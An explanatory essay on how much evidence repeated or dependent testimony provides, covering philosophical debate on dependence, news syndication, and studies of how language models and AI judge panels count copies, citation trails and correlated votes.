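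Workplace rumours suit Coady's argument better. Research going back to the 1940s found that they tend to be accurate and to grow more so over time. Alexandra points out that colleagues have a stake in getting them right, that several colleagues are likely to have relevant information, and that they know which of them are unreliable. People who pass on a claim about strangers to other strangers may have none of these advantages.

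Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection to the received view is more general. She begins by narrowing the view she is objecting to. Two experts who separately read a new book and accept its thesis both depend on the book, but each also brings some expertise to it. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe the thesis than a novice who hears from one. Lackey therefore thinks the received view is plausible only for beliefs that rest completely on a single source.

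Lackey then distinguishes two ways of relying on a source. An autonomous follower assesses whether the source is reliable, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares the new belief with what they already believe. She considers this the minimum for forming a belief rationally. A non-autonomous follower merely parrots the source.

Lackey argues that if Chad relied on Beth autonomously, his agreement adds support, because he has either checked her answer or at least judged her reliable. If he parroted her, he would have copied nonsense just as readily. In that case he is not an epistemic peer of Anna and Beth (someone with equally good evidence and an equal ability to assess it), and his irrationality is reason enough to ignore him. If Anna and Beth were equally irrational, none of the three answers would be worth much. Lackey concludes that no special principle about dependence is needed,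 and that a peer's belief can add weight even when it depends completely on another's.

### One chicken-sexer against millions

Barnett's reply begins by separating two kinds of peer, a distinction borrowed from David Christensen. Rationality peers are equally likely to form rational beliefs on a subject, while accuracy peers are equally likely to form accurate ones. A mathematics student who regularly makes two errors that cancel out may score as well as one who reasons correctly, so the two can be accuracy peers without being rationality peers.

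A parrot that copies all of Beth's answers is her accuracy peer, because their answers always match. Anyone who defines peers by accuracy, as Elga does, needs a principle about dependence to explain why the parrot adds nothing. But Lackey explicitly defines peers by rationality, so Barnett doesn't treat this as a major objection to her argument. He needs a case in which everyone is both rational and accurate, but extra opinions add nothing.

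His case is about telling a chicken's sex by looking at it. Dawn uses method A, which relies on the chicken's head movements. Millions of other people use method B, which relies on its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, everyone has equally good evidence for the method they use, and nobody misapplies their method. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male.

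Barnett argues that an onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely. One of the methods must be wrong about this chicken. Since the methods are equally reliable, there must be about as many chickens that only A gets wrong as chickens that only B gets wrong, and the onlooker has no reason to think this chicken is in one group rather than the other.

A defender of Lackey could object that Dawn and the others have different evidence and so are not peers. Barnett answers by supposing that they all know both methods and happen to use different ones. He also offers a version without Dawn, in which the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male whether one user of method B says so or millions do.

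That exact equality holds only if people never make mistakes in applying the methods. If each person got the method's result backwards 5% of the time, a single user of method B would be right 86% of the time, and the agreement of millions would raise the estimate to 90%. The extra people would be checking that the first had applied the method correctly, but they still couldn't show whether the method was right about this chicken.

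None of the millions copied anyone, and they may all have discovered the method separately. Kelly credits Hartry Field with the same observation: if two people are known to respond to evidence in the same way, their shared answer is one piece of evidence, even if neither influenced the other. The case is less damaging to what Lackey says about copying, because users of method B don't rely on one another at all, so the question of whether they do so autonomously doesn't apply. Barnett does establish that millions of rational, accurate people can agree and provide no more evidence than one of them would.

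### Predicting the second opinion

Barnett defines dependence by predictability rather than copying. Chad's belief is completely dependent on Beth's if an observer who knew Beth's answer, but had not yet learned Chad's, could rationally be certain what Chad's would be. In that case, the two beliefs together provide no more evidence than Beth's alone. The observer must not yet know Chad's answer because otherwise every opinion would count as predictable once someone had heard it. The account covers both the parrot and the millions who use method B.

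It also explains why some copied answers count. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers and then checks them. If he never changes an answer, his agreement was certain in advance and adds nothing. If he keeps all her right answers and corrects half of her mistakes, he is twice as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one. That ratio of 2 raises the estimate from 83% to 91%.

The case looks harder for Barnett when Chad copies Beth because he judges her reliable, since Chad never checks the answer. But if the observer doesn't know what Chad thinks of Beth, Chad's agreement isn't a given, and it reveals that he thinks well of her. If the observer already knows this, Chad's copying adds nothing. In Barnett's example, Chad falls ill and misses the exam, but his good opinion of Beth is still a reason to trust her answer.

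The same reasoning applies when one person persuades another. If Beth convinces Chad with an argument, the value of his agreement depends on how likely he was to accept a good argument from her and how likely to accept a bad one. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have accepted either, his agreement adds little.

Dependence can also vary from one answer to the next. In another of Barnett's examples, Beth writes her confidence beside each answer. Chad copies the answers she is 90% sure of, her highest level of confidence, and works out the rest himself. His agreement therefore adds evidence only on the questions she was less sure about.

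An opinion can be hard to predict and still add no evidence. Suppose that Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her otherwise. Nobody can be certain what he will write, and he is right more often than not, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer can learn from his only whether he rolled a six. Barnett treats this as a mixture of two defects, dependence on Beth and dependence on an irrelevant die. Chad agrees with Beth five times out of six whether she is right or wrong, so Goldman's ratio is 1, which means his agreement is no evidence that she is right.

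The value of an opinion also depends on which other opinions the listener has already heard. If Dawn asks Anna, Beth and Chad, who all work independently, and adopts the majority answer, she may be the most reliable of the four. She would then be a good person to ask first, but her answer adds nothing for someone who already knows the other three.

*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024) challenges a proof by Finnur Dellsén, which concludes that agreement among experts is more reliable when they decide more independently. Wright shows that the proof assumes closely connected experts are no more likely than others to agree on a truth. If they were instead no more likely than others to agree on a falsehood, the conclusion would be reversed. Experts who explain their reasoning to one another may rule out errors that none of them could have ruled out alone.

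Some invented figures show why this matters for predictability. Suppose that half of all hypotheses are true, and that two experts each accept 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. If they judge independently, they will both accept 64% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones, so a hypothesis they both accept is 16 times as likely to be true as false. If discussion helps them recognise truths together, they might both accept 76% of the true ones and still only 4% of the false ones, which would raise the ratio to 19. If discussion spreads mistakes, they might both accept 64% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones, which would lower the ratio to 4, the same as for one expert alone.

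In both of the cases with discussion, when one expert accepts a hypothesis, the other accepts it 80% of the time. Their agreement is equally predictable in both cases, but it is worth almost five times as much in one as in the other. Barnett's definition of complete independence avoids this problem because, like Dietrich and Spiekermann's, it holds the truth fixed. Predictability is a good test for worthless copies, but it can't measure how much other opinions are worth.

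Some kinds of dependence even make agreement more valuable. Barnett describes two contrarians who are each right five times out of six and disagree as often as that record allows, which is a third of the time. They are never both wrong, so whenever they agree, they are right. A more realistic pair would be two colleagues with weaknesses in different areas.

### When nobody knows who copied

The student in the exam room saw Chad looking at Beth's paper, but an assistant that reads "they both said the same" usually has no such clue. Suppose Chad is equally likely to have copied Beth blindly or to have worked alone. He would then agree with her 11 times in 12 if she were right and 7 times in 12 if she were wrong. His agreement raises the probability that she is right from 83% to 89%, compared with 96% if he had certainly worked alone. It also raises the probability that he copied from 50% to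 58%, because only copying guarantees agreement.

This suspicion grows with the number of people who agree. Suppose a user accurately reports that nine classmates gave the same answer. If it was equally likely beforehand that eight had copied the ninth or that all nine had worked alone, the estimate is 86%, slightly lower than for two classmates. As with the witnesses at the police line-up, unanimity among so many fallible people suggests that they agree for some reason other than being right.

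In the original exam, Anna disagrees with the other two. The table shows the chance that Beth and Chad are right, depending on what the student knows about Chad. The last column assumes that if Chad copied, he chose to copy Beth with the same skill as before.

| What the student knows about Chad | If any copying was blind | If any copying followed a careful choice |
|---|---|---|
| He copied Beth | 50% | 60% |
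| He is equally likely to have copied or worked alone | 61% | 69% |
| He worked alone | 83% | 83% |

The received view, applied strictly, gives the figures for blind copying, and Coady and Lackey would expect many real followers to be closer to the last column. Barnett's account can produce either, depending on how Chad chose. All of them would ignore a known parrot and give full weight to a friend who worked alone. They also all favour Beth's answer when the student doesn't know whether Chad copied, though by less than a count of two against one suggests. (Dependence doesn't have to make majorities useless. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, shows that a majority is still more reliable than its average member if the dependence is moderate and the members are fairly competent.)

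The advice differs most when the assistant learns that a group has followed one person. Suppose the cardiologists who reject a treatment all took their view from one senior colleague. On a strict reading of the received view, the assistant has only one opinion to go on. Coady would add that cardiologists are well placed to judge which of their colleagues to trust. That point is fair if they could easily have followed someone else, but weak if they defer because of rank.

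On Barnett's account, the assistant should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it already trusts the senior cardiologist because colleagues think highly of them, it shouldn't trust them more on learning that those colleagues follow their advice. The assistant can ask the user whether any of those colleagues has ever disagreed with the cardiologist. If they sometimes do, their agreement this time is stronger evidence.

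Unlike the student, an assistant can often work on the question itself. Kelly holds that a reasonable belief depends both on the original evidence and on what other people conclude from it, and that the weight of each varies. In one of his cases, a mathematician has a sound proof, but one colleague after another examines it separately and declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is correct. If the later colleagues had just repeated the first one's verdict, the mathematician would have much less reason to doubt the proof.

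Sometimes the original evidence is strong enough to settle the matter. Kelly discusses friends who split a restaurant bill equally. One calculates each share as $43, while another, normally just as good at arithmetic, gets $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first friend can dismiss the second answer. An assistant that can see the bill can do the same, even if the user reports that everyone at the table agrees on $450.

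## One news story printed by several outlets

Newspapers often print one another's text, usually by arrangement. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched another outlet's article in the sample. The study compared overlapping five-word sequences from the first 2,000 characters of each article, and counted two articles as a match if about 60% or more of their combined sequences appeared in both. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so probably missed the match when an article had just one copy elsewhere in the archive.

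Metales and colleagues then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 27 pairs, the program had matched only boilerplate, such as login pages, but filtering out such text left the overall figure at 18.9%. Of the other 123 pairs, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces, eight reproduced a press release, and one was an aggregator's copy.

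A user who says "it was in five newspapers" may be describing one reporter's work. If so, the five articles share a single evidence root, the original observation or document from which reports descend. A reprint can still add a little evidence, because an editor may have judged the story sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency is right 90% of the time about a claim that the assistant considers 50% likely. One agency story raises the estimate to 90%. If two more editors run every true story but each drop one false story in five, each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and the estimate rises to 93%. Two more reporters who investigated separately, and were as reliable as the agency, would raise it to 99.9%.

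Even 93% is too high, because many editors print agency copy without checking it, and a search finds the outlets that ran the story but not the ones that turned it down.

### Three reprints instead of one report

Metales and colleagues tested how four models count reprints by giving them 80 false claims about invented people. Each claim came with one or more reports from invented outlets, and the model had to answer "true" or "false". When the claims came without reports, the models accepted at most 1% of them. The table shows how many they accepted with different kinds of support.

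| Support for the false claim | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
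| Three identical reports, with a table naming their common source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had only the reports to go on, so accepting a false claim was not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. Llama and phi4 made a clearer mistake in being so persuaded by three identical reports when one had not persuaded them. The note explicitly identified the three reports as one source, but it made no significant difference to either model.

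Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets rather than to repetition, because it accepted claims no more often with three copies from one outlet than with a single report. phi4 responded to both. Acceptance did not rise steadily with the number of copies for either model, and with ten copies it fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. This resembles the police line-up, where too much agreement is a reason for suspicion, but there are more ordinary explanations. Llama also accepted fewer claims when unrelated reports made the prompt as long as the one with ten copies, and some of phi4's answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict.

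A note saying that three reports come from one source should leave a reader about as confident as a single report would. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this when Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer. It was unsure about 89% of the claims supported by a single report and about all of those with the note. The forced choice exaggerated the note's effect and made Pro's response look like an overreaction, because Pro accepted 64% of claims with one report but rejected every claim with the note, including the true ones.

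Adding the "unsure" option also shows an effect of copying that is mostly not visible in the table. With this option, Pro accepted 11% of claims after one report, 59% after three identical reports and 100% after three worded differently. Different wording is some evidence of separate reporting, but weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can now reword an article in seconds. Adding a false note that identical reports were independent didn't make Pro or any of the other models accept significantly more claims.

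Acceptance also fell, to 50% for Pro and 55% for phi4, when the identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News. This is reasonable, because three rival newsrooms are unlikely to write the same sentences independently.

According to Metales and colleagues' summary, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models prefer institutional sources, but that repeating what a less credible source said can reverse this preference.

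### The same mistake in people

People can also mistake repetition for agreement. Yousif, Aboody and Keil's 2019 paper *The Illusion of Consensus* reported four experiments in which participants were about equally confident in a conclusion whether several reports drew on separate primary sources or all on the same one. This happened even when participants had just said that separate sources would be more believable.

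*Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, a 2022 paper by Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes, qualified the finding by suggesting that the illusion arises when people can't tell whether the primary sources are independent. When the experimenters made it clear that the sources were independent, participants did distinguish several sources from one repeated source. Someone who sees four articles citing four studies may reasonably wonder whether the studies shared data or a research team.

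Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating linked reports as if they were independent. Pilditch and colleagues noted that lay people are prone to it when sources share evidence. So when a user reports that "everyone is saying it", an assistant can't rely on the user to have discounted the copies.

### Five pages and one forum post

Professional fact-checkers often leave the page they are reading to trace a repeated claim back to its origin. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether language models use the citation trail when all of it is in the prompt. Each of its 100 scenarios contains five web pages about something fictional, such as the founding of a town called Veramoor in 1204. Every page gives the same answer, but the citations all lead to one weak origin: an anonymous forum guess, a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit, a low-quality content site,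 or fiction that others took as fact. Jiao and colleagues counted a response as an error, which they call laundering, if it presented the claim as established.

A model could avoid all of these errors by doubting everything, so Jiao and colleagues wrote control versions of 96 scenarios in which at least two independent primary records supported the claim. Error rates on the weak-origin scenarios ranged from 0% to 96% across twelve models. The six worst models explicitly cited agreement between sources in 79% of the answers that presented the claim as established.

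The controls had more sources than the weak-origin scenarios, and better ones. To separate the effects of number and quality, Jiao and colleagues used another 100 pairs of scenarios, all written in the same neutral style. The two versions in each pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages were based on one registry entry or two. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

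| Model | Weak origin presented as fact | Controls accepted | Neutral pages accepted, one origin | Neutral pages accepted, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
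| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |

Haiku and Sonnet almost never accepted a claim with a weak origin, but the last two columns suggest that they were mainly responding to the origin's wording. When the origin no longer sounded like a guess, they accepted most claims that rested on one source, almost as many as they accepted with two. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively because of the citations. Jiao and colleagues caution that a model that gave the same answer in both versions may have taken the citations into account but had a threshold that put both versions on the same side. Treating a single registry entry as enough to establish a date, for instance, isn't absurd.

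They also rewrote the neutral pages to present each origin's claim as a personal guess. All twelve models then rejected nearly every claim, even when two independent guesses supported it. That may be too dismissive when the claim is very specific. If two strangers separately guess that a town dates from 1204, they most likely either know something or share a source nobody has mentioned.

### Knowing the source and using it

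Several models could identify weak sourcing but still presented claims based on it as fact. When asked directly about the sourcing, GPT-4o correctly marked 97 of the 100 scenarios as weak or circular, but it presented 72 of the same claims as fact in its ordinary answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked all 100 correctly and presented 29 as fact. Similarly, the participants who preferred separate sources in principle were just as confident without them.

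Giving a model more information about the sources didn't always prevent errors. When Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an explicit list of which page cited which, it still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established. When they told it that the sourcing was weak or circular, it presented none as established. Adding an editor's note to one of the pages, saying that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, worked nearly as well, with no model's error rate above 4%.

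The gap matters when one model reads the pages and another answers from its summary. When GPT-4o answered from its own summaries, it presented 76 of the 100 weak claims as fact, because the summaries left out what it could have said about the sources. Attaching its own verdict on the sourcing to each summary reduced this to three. Given correct verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8, four cheaper OpenAI models presented none of their combined 400 weak claims as fact and accepted all 384 controls.

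However, the cheaper models were only following the label. In a test with a less capable labeller, they presented 159 of 164 weak claims as established when the sources were wrongly labelled as independent. The label is therefore another report that the answering model cannot check. A developer who uses this method has to test the labeller on both weak and well-supported claims, since one that called everything weak would stop models from presenting weak claims as established but would also spoil their answers about well-supported ones.

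### Two papers from one clinical trial

Medical publications can share a source without copying any text. A clinical trial may produce a main report, then papers on subgroups, side effects or longer-term outcomes. The later papers can contain useful new results, but they all depend on the same patients and randomisation. If chance put healthier patients in the treatment group, that imbalance affects every paper. Reviewers who combine medical studies therefore link all the reports of a trial and treat the trial as the unit of evidence.

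In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do the same. In one case, about the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, the model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

When asked which of the two additions was independent, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, it saw only one addition and had to assess the combined evidence. It marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It made the same mistake in every attempt with an asthma drug and a kidney-disease treatment, for a total of 15 errors in 15 attempts. These count as three cases rather than 15, because the five attempts in each case repeated the same prompt.

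Krishna and colleagues scored whether the model called the paper independent corroboration, not how strongly it believed that the drug worked. Wrongly calling the paper independent is a narrower error than believing a false claim, because a model could reach the right conclusion about erenumab and still misstate how many trials supported it. The miscount would matter more if the original trial had been flawed or if another trial had found the opposite.

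Two differences may explain why GPT-5.5 failed here although it was among the best models in LaunderBench. In LaunderBench, the pages cite one another, and the later ones add nothing to the claim. A second paper from STRIVE has its own title and results, and is linked to the first by the trial they share rather than by a trail of citations. The models in LaunderBench were also instructed to say how well established the answer was, which was not part of the instructions here.

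In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues supplied study identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four out of five to none in both cases, and it still credited the separate trial. The instruction didn't help Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, which still miscounted every time. Some of the smaller models' other answers broke the required format, so the researchers couldn't score them.

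### Why exact repetition sometimes has little effect

GPT-5.5 was never misled when the added document exactly repeated one it had seen. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found something similar in most of the nine open-weight models they tested for repetition. They gave each model arithmetic problems and a message from a calculator tool that reported a wrong answer. They then repeated the message word for word, up to eight times, and measured how much this changed the log-odds of the wrong answer against the right one.

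Eight messages had about the same total effect as one, though eight independent and equally reliable messages should have had eight times the effect. One message moved Llama 3.1 8B by 15.5 on average, and eight moved it by 14.9. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 42.7 and 46.3. Gemma 4 E4B had the largest increase, from 22.6 to 28.6.

These models were not especially careful with evidence, since a single wrong message produced a shift of 15.5, which multiplies the odds by about five million. They gave a second message less weight than the first even when it wasn't a copy, although Kawada and Kellis found that repeating the same message usually added less still. Qwen3 32B was an exception, because it discounted repeats about as much as other later messages.

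The arithmetic test differed from the study by Metales and colleagues in several ways that could explain the contrast. One tool returned the same message several times, whereas most of the copied news reports carried the names of different outlets. When Metales and colleagues put three copies under one outlet's name, Llama 3.2 also ignored the repetition. The different names seem to have made the copies look like separate sources.

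The tests also differed in how much repetition could change the answers. Llama 3.2 and phi4 only occasionally called a claim true after a single news report, so further copies could change many answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash already called 93% of the claims true after one report, so counting "true" answers can show little further effect from repetition. The subject may matter too, because models can work out an arithmetic answer themselves but have no information about an invented person beyond the reports.

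Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used one design to test the separate effects of repetition, extra speakers and extra sources. Their fictional scenarios contain conflicting reports about, for example, where an object is or which version of a schedule applies, and the model has to choose between two answers. The researchers first repeated a report, then had another speaker relay the same record, and finally gave that speaker a separate record. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the rate at which the model chose one answer. A negative number is a shift towards the other.

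| Model | Repeating the report | Another speaker, same record | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

All five models responded most to a separate record, as they should. Extra speakers affected them much less than extra outlets affected Llama 3.2. One likely reason is that the scenarios state which record each speaker is relaying, but these models also differ from Llama 3.2, and most are much larger. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most susceptible to plain repetition. GPT-6 Sol moved the other way, as if repeating a report made it less credible.

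These figures don't measure how much each model weighs independence in every setting. In another part of the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence. There, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point, while track records moved them by 94. A model can therefore take independence into account in one test and still neglect it when another feature of the evidence is more prominent.

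### Removing the copies first

If a model doesn't reliably discount copies, a developer can remove them before the model reads the evidence. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a small model that keeps learning from the news. A second model, the judge, decided which claims the small model should learn. Each false claim appeared in one original report and ten copies. The judge saw either all the reports or only the earliest report from each group that a copy detector had linked.

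Every judge accepted a smaller share of false claims when shown only one report per group. The share fell from 57% to 33% for phi4, for example, and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 75% to 65%, because removing copies can't help much when a judge already accepts the claim after one report. The share of true claims accepted fell by no more than 4.2 percentage points.

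The detector caught 92% of copies with light edits, such as a missing agency credit or a shortened ending. With ten copies, there is still a 57% chance that at least one goes undetected and looks to the judge like a second source. Someone spreading a false claim can raise that chance by making more copies. Because of these missed copies, a simple rule of accepting any claim with two apparently separate sources let through 57% of the false claims. It also rejected half the true ones, because only one source had reported them.

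Metales and colleagues had three language models reword 200 articles each, and this detector caught none of the 600 results. They then compared names, dates, numbers and quotations instead of phrasing. A reworded article usually keeps these, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to add new ones. If fewer than 40% of such items in the later report were new, the program treated it as a copy. This caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

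Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used them to test the two methods together. The table shows the share of false claims that each judge accepted before and after the program removed the copies it found.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, before and after | Llama 3.2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copies | 57% → 9% | 56% → 7% |
| Rewrites | 67% → 14% | 62% → 9% |
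| Rewrites with invented details | 67% → 34% | 62% → 25% |
| Two sources that agreed on the claim without copying | 62% → 61% | 30% → 30% |

The first row overstates how well the text detector works, because Metales and colleagues had used the same detector to find those groups of copies, so the rewrites are a fairer test. Llama's acceptance of true claims also fell more than phi4's, by 10 percentage points compared with 2.4, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept those.

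This method cannot detect collusion. Two outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately look independent, and anyone who seeds a claim across many websites can create the same appearance. The method also fails when nobody means to deceive. Journalists who rework an agency story or press release often add names and figures, and the comparison of names and numbers recognised only 17% of such articles. The program counts the rest as separate sources.

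The text alone can't always show whether one report came from another, so the other evidence is mostly outside the story. Metales and colleagues suggest agency credits, ownership records, publication times and shared mistakes. An assistant that finds a claim in five newspapers can check these before counting them as five independent sources. If it has only the user's word that five newspapers ran the story, it can ask which ones, and whether they credited an agency or quoted the same person.

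## A panel of AI models that votes the same way

Removing copies leaves reports from sources that each did some work of their own. Several AI models that answer a question separately seem to fit this description, and developers often take a majority vote among them. The classic argument for trusting such a vote is a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It was the first of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls jury theorems, which relate a group's accuracy to its size.

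Condorcet's theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is more than 50% likely to judge the question correctly, that the votes are independent, and that everyone votes for the answer they believe. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

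When competence is below one half, larger groups do worse. If every voter in a group of 101 has a competence of 0.4, the majority is right only 2% of the time. Someone who knew this would usually be right to bet against the majority, but a listener seldom knows which questions a group tends to get wrong.

### Why "90% agree" has no definite weight

The weight of a particular tally depends on the margin in votes, as List (2002) shows in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. If competence is *p*, each vote for a claim multiplies its odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes therefore cancel in pairs:

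likelihood ratio = [p/(1 − p)]ᵐ, where m = votes for − votes against

The table gives the ratio for several tallies at a competence of 0.6.

| Votes for and against | Share in favour | Margin | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 8 | 26 |
| 54 to 46 | 54% | 8 | 26 |
| 12 to 0 | 100% | 12 | 130 |
| 507 to 493 | 50.7% | 14 | 292 |
| 90 to 10 | 90% | 80 | about 10¹⁴ |

List compares a vote of 12 to 0 with one of 507 to 493. The second has the larger margin, 14 votes rather than 12, though most people would probably find the first more convincing.

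An assistant that hears "90% of them agree" therefore can't tell whether the evidence is modest or overwhelming until it knows how many voted. "Most of them agree" is even vaguer. A majority of 11 could be 6 to 5, with a ratio of 1.5, or 11 to 0, with a ratio of 86. If the assistant knows only that a majority of the 11 voted for the claim, the ratio is 3.1.

The percentage of voters who agree matters again if voters are better at recognising true claims than false ones, or the reverse. Suppose voters accept 80% of true claims but also 40% of false ones. A vote of 9 to 1 is then evidence for the claim by about 170 to 1. A vote of 54 to 46 has the same margin, but it is strong evidence *against* the claim, by nearly 500,000 to 1. A true claim would get about 80 votes out of 100 and a false one about 40, and 54 is much closer to 40.

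### Jurors who share the same evidence

A ratio of 10¹⁴ is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. Dietrich and List (2004) question one of them, independence, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors see the evidence presented in court rather than the crime itself, so the truth affects their votes only through that evidence. The evidence can mislead even a perfect juror, for instance if the murderer borrowed an innocent man's coat.

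Dietrich and List prove that, as such a jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases and each juror has a 60% chance of reading it correctly. A single juror is then right 58% of the time. The majority of a 101-member jury is right 88% of the time, and no jury can do better than 90%. If the 101 jurors were just as accurate individually but fully independent, their majority would be right 95% of the time, and larger juries could approach certainty.

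Adding more voters can't make up for a fallible source they all share, as with the friends who repeated one weather forecast. Here the likelihood ratio of a verdict can never exceed 9, so a court that started with a 50% probability of guilt and required 95% could never convict.

A group can even be less accurate than its members. Suppose each voter is right 95% of the time on half of all questions and 40% of the time on the other half, which tend to mislead people. Each voter is then right 67.5% of the time overall, well above one half. A majority vote of nine is right only 63% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large group only 50%, because the large group gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong.

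### How often models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so they may well be misled by the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

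Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore makes its members more likely to repeat one another's errors.

Later studies found similar patterns in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

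AI models can agree for reasons other than shared knowledge. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as its actual votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated this number from the correlations between judges' errors. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they judged whether one sentence follows from another. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two explanations fits a story, and in RewardBench,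 they chose the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

The panel never clearly beat its best judge, although a developer would need an answer key to know which judge that was. Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy made little difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

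Kohli's results for unanimous votes are the most useful for an assistant that is told "all nine models agree". On MNLI, the judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

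Some of this correlation may come from the answer key. For the first three datasets, the key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed. If several models prefer the same defensible minority reading, that counts as a shared error. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, since the effective number of independent votes was only 2.7 on the MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same three datasets.

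A larger panel doesn't help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three human-annotated sources and found that 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by a similar measure. The number depends on what one wants from the panel. The same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human annotators when measured by how closely it reproduced the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the variety of its errors.

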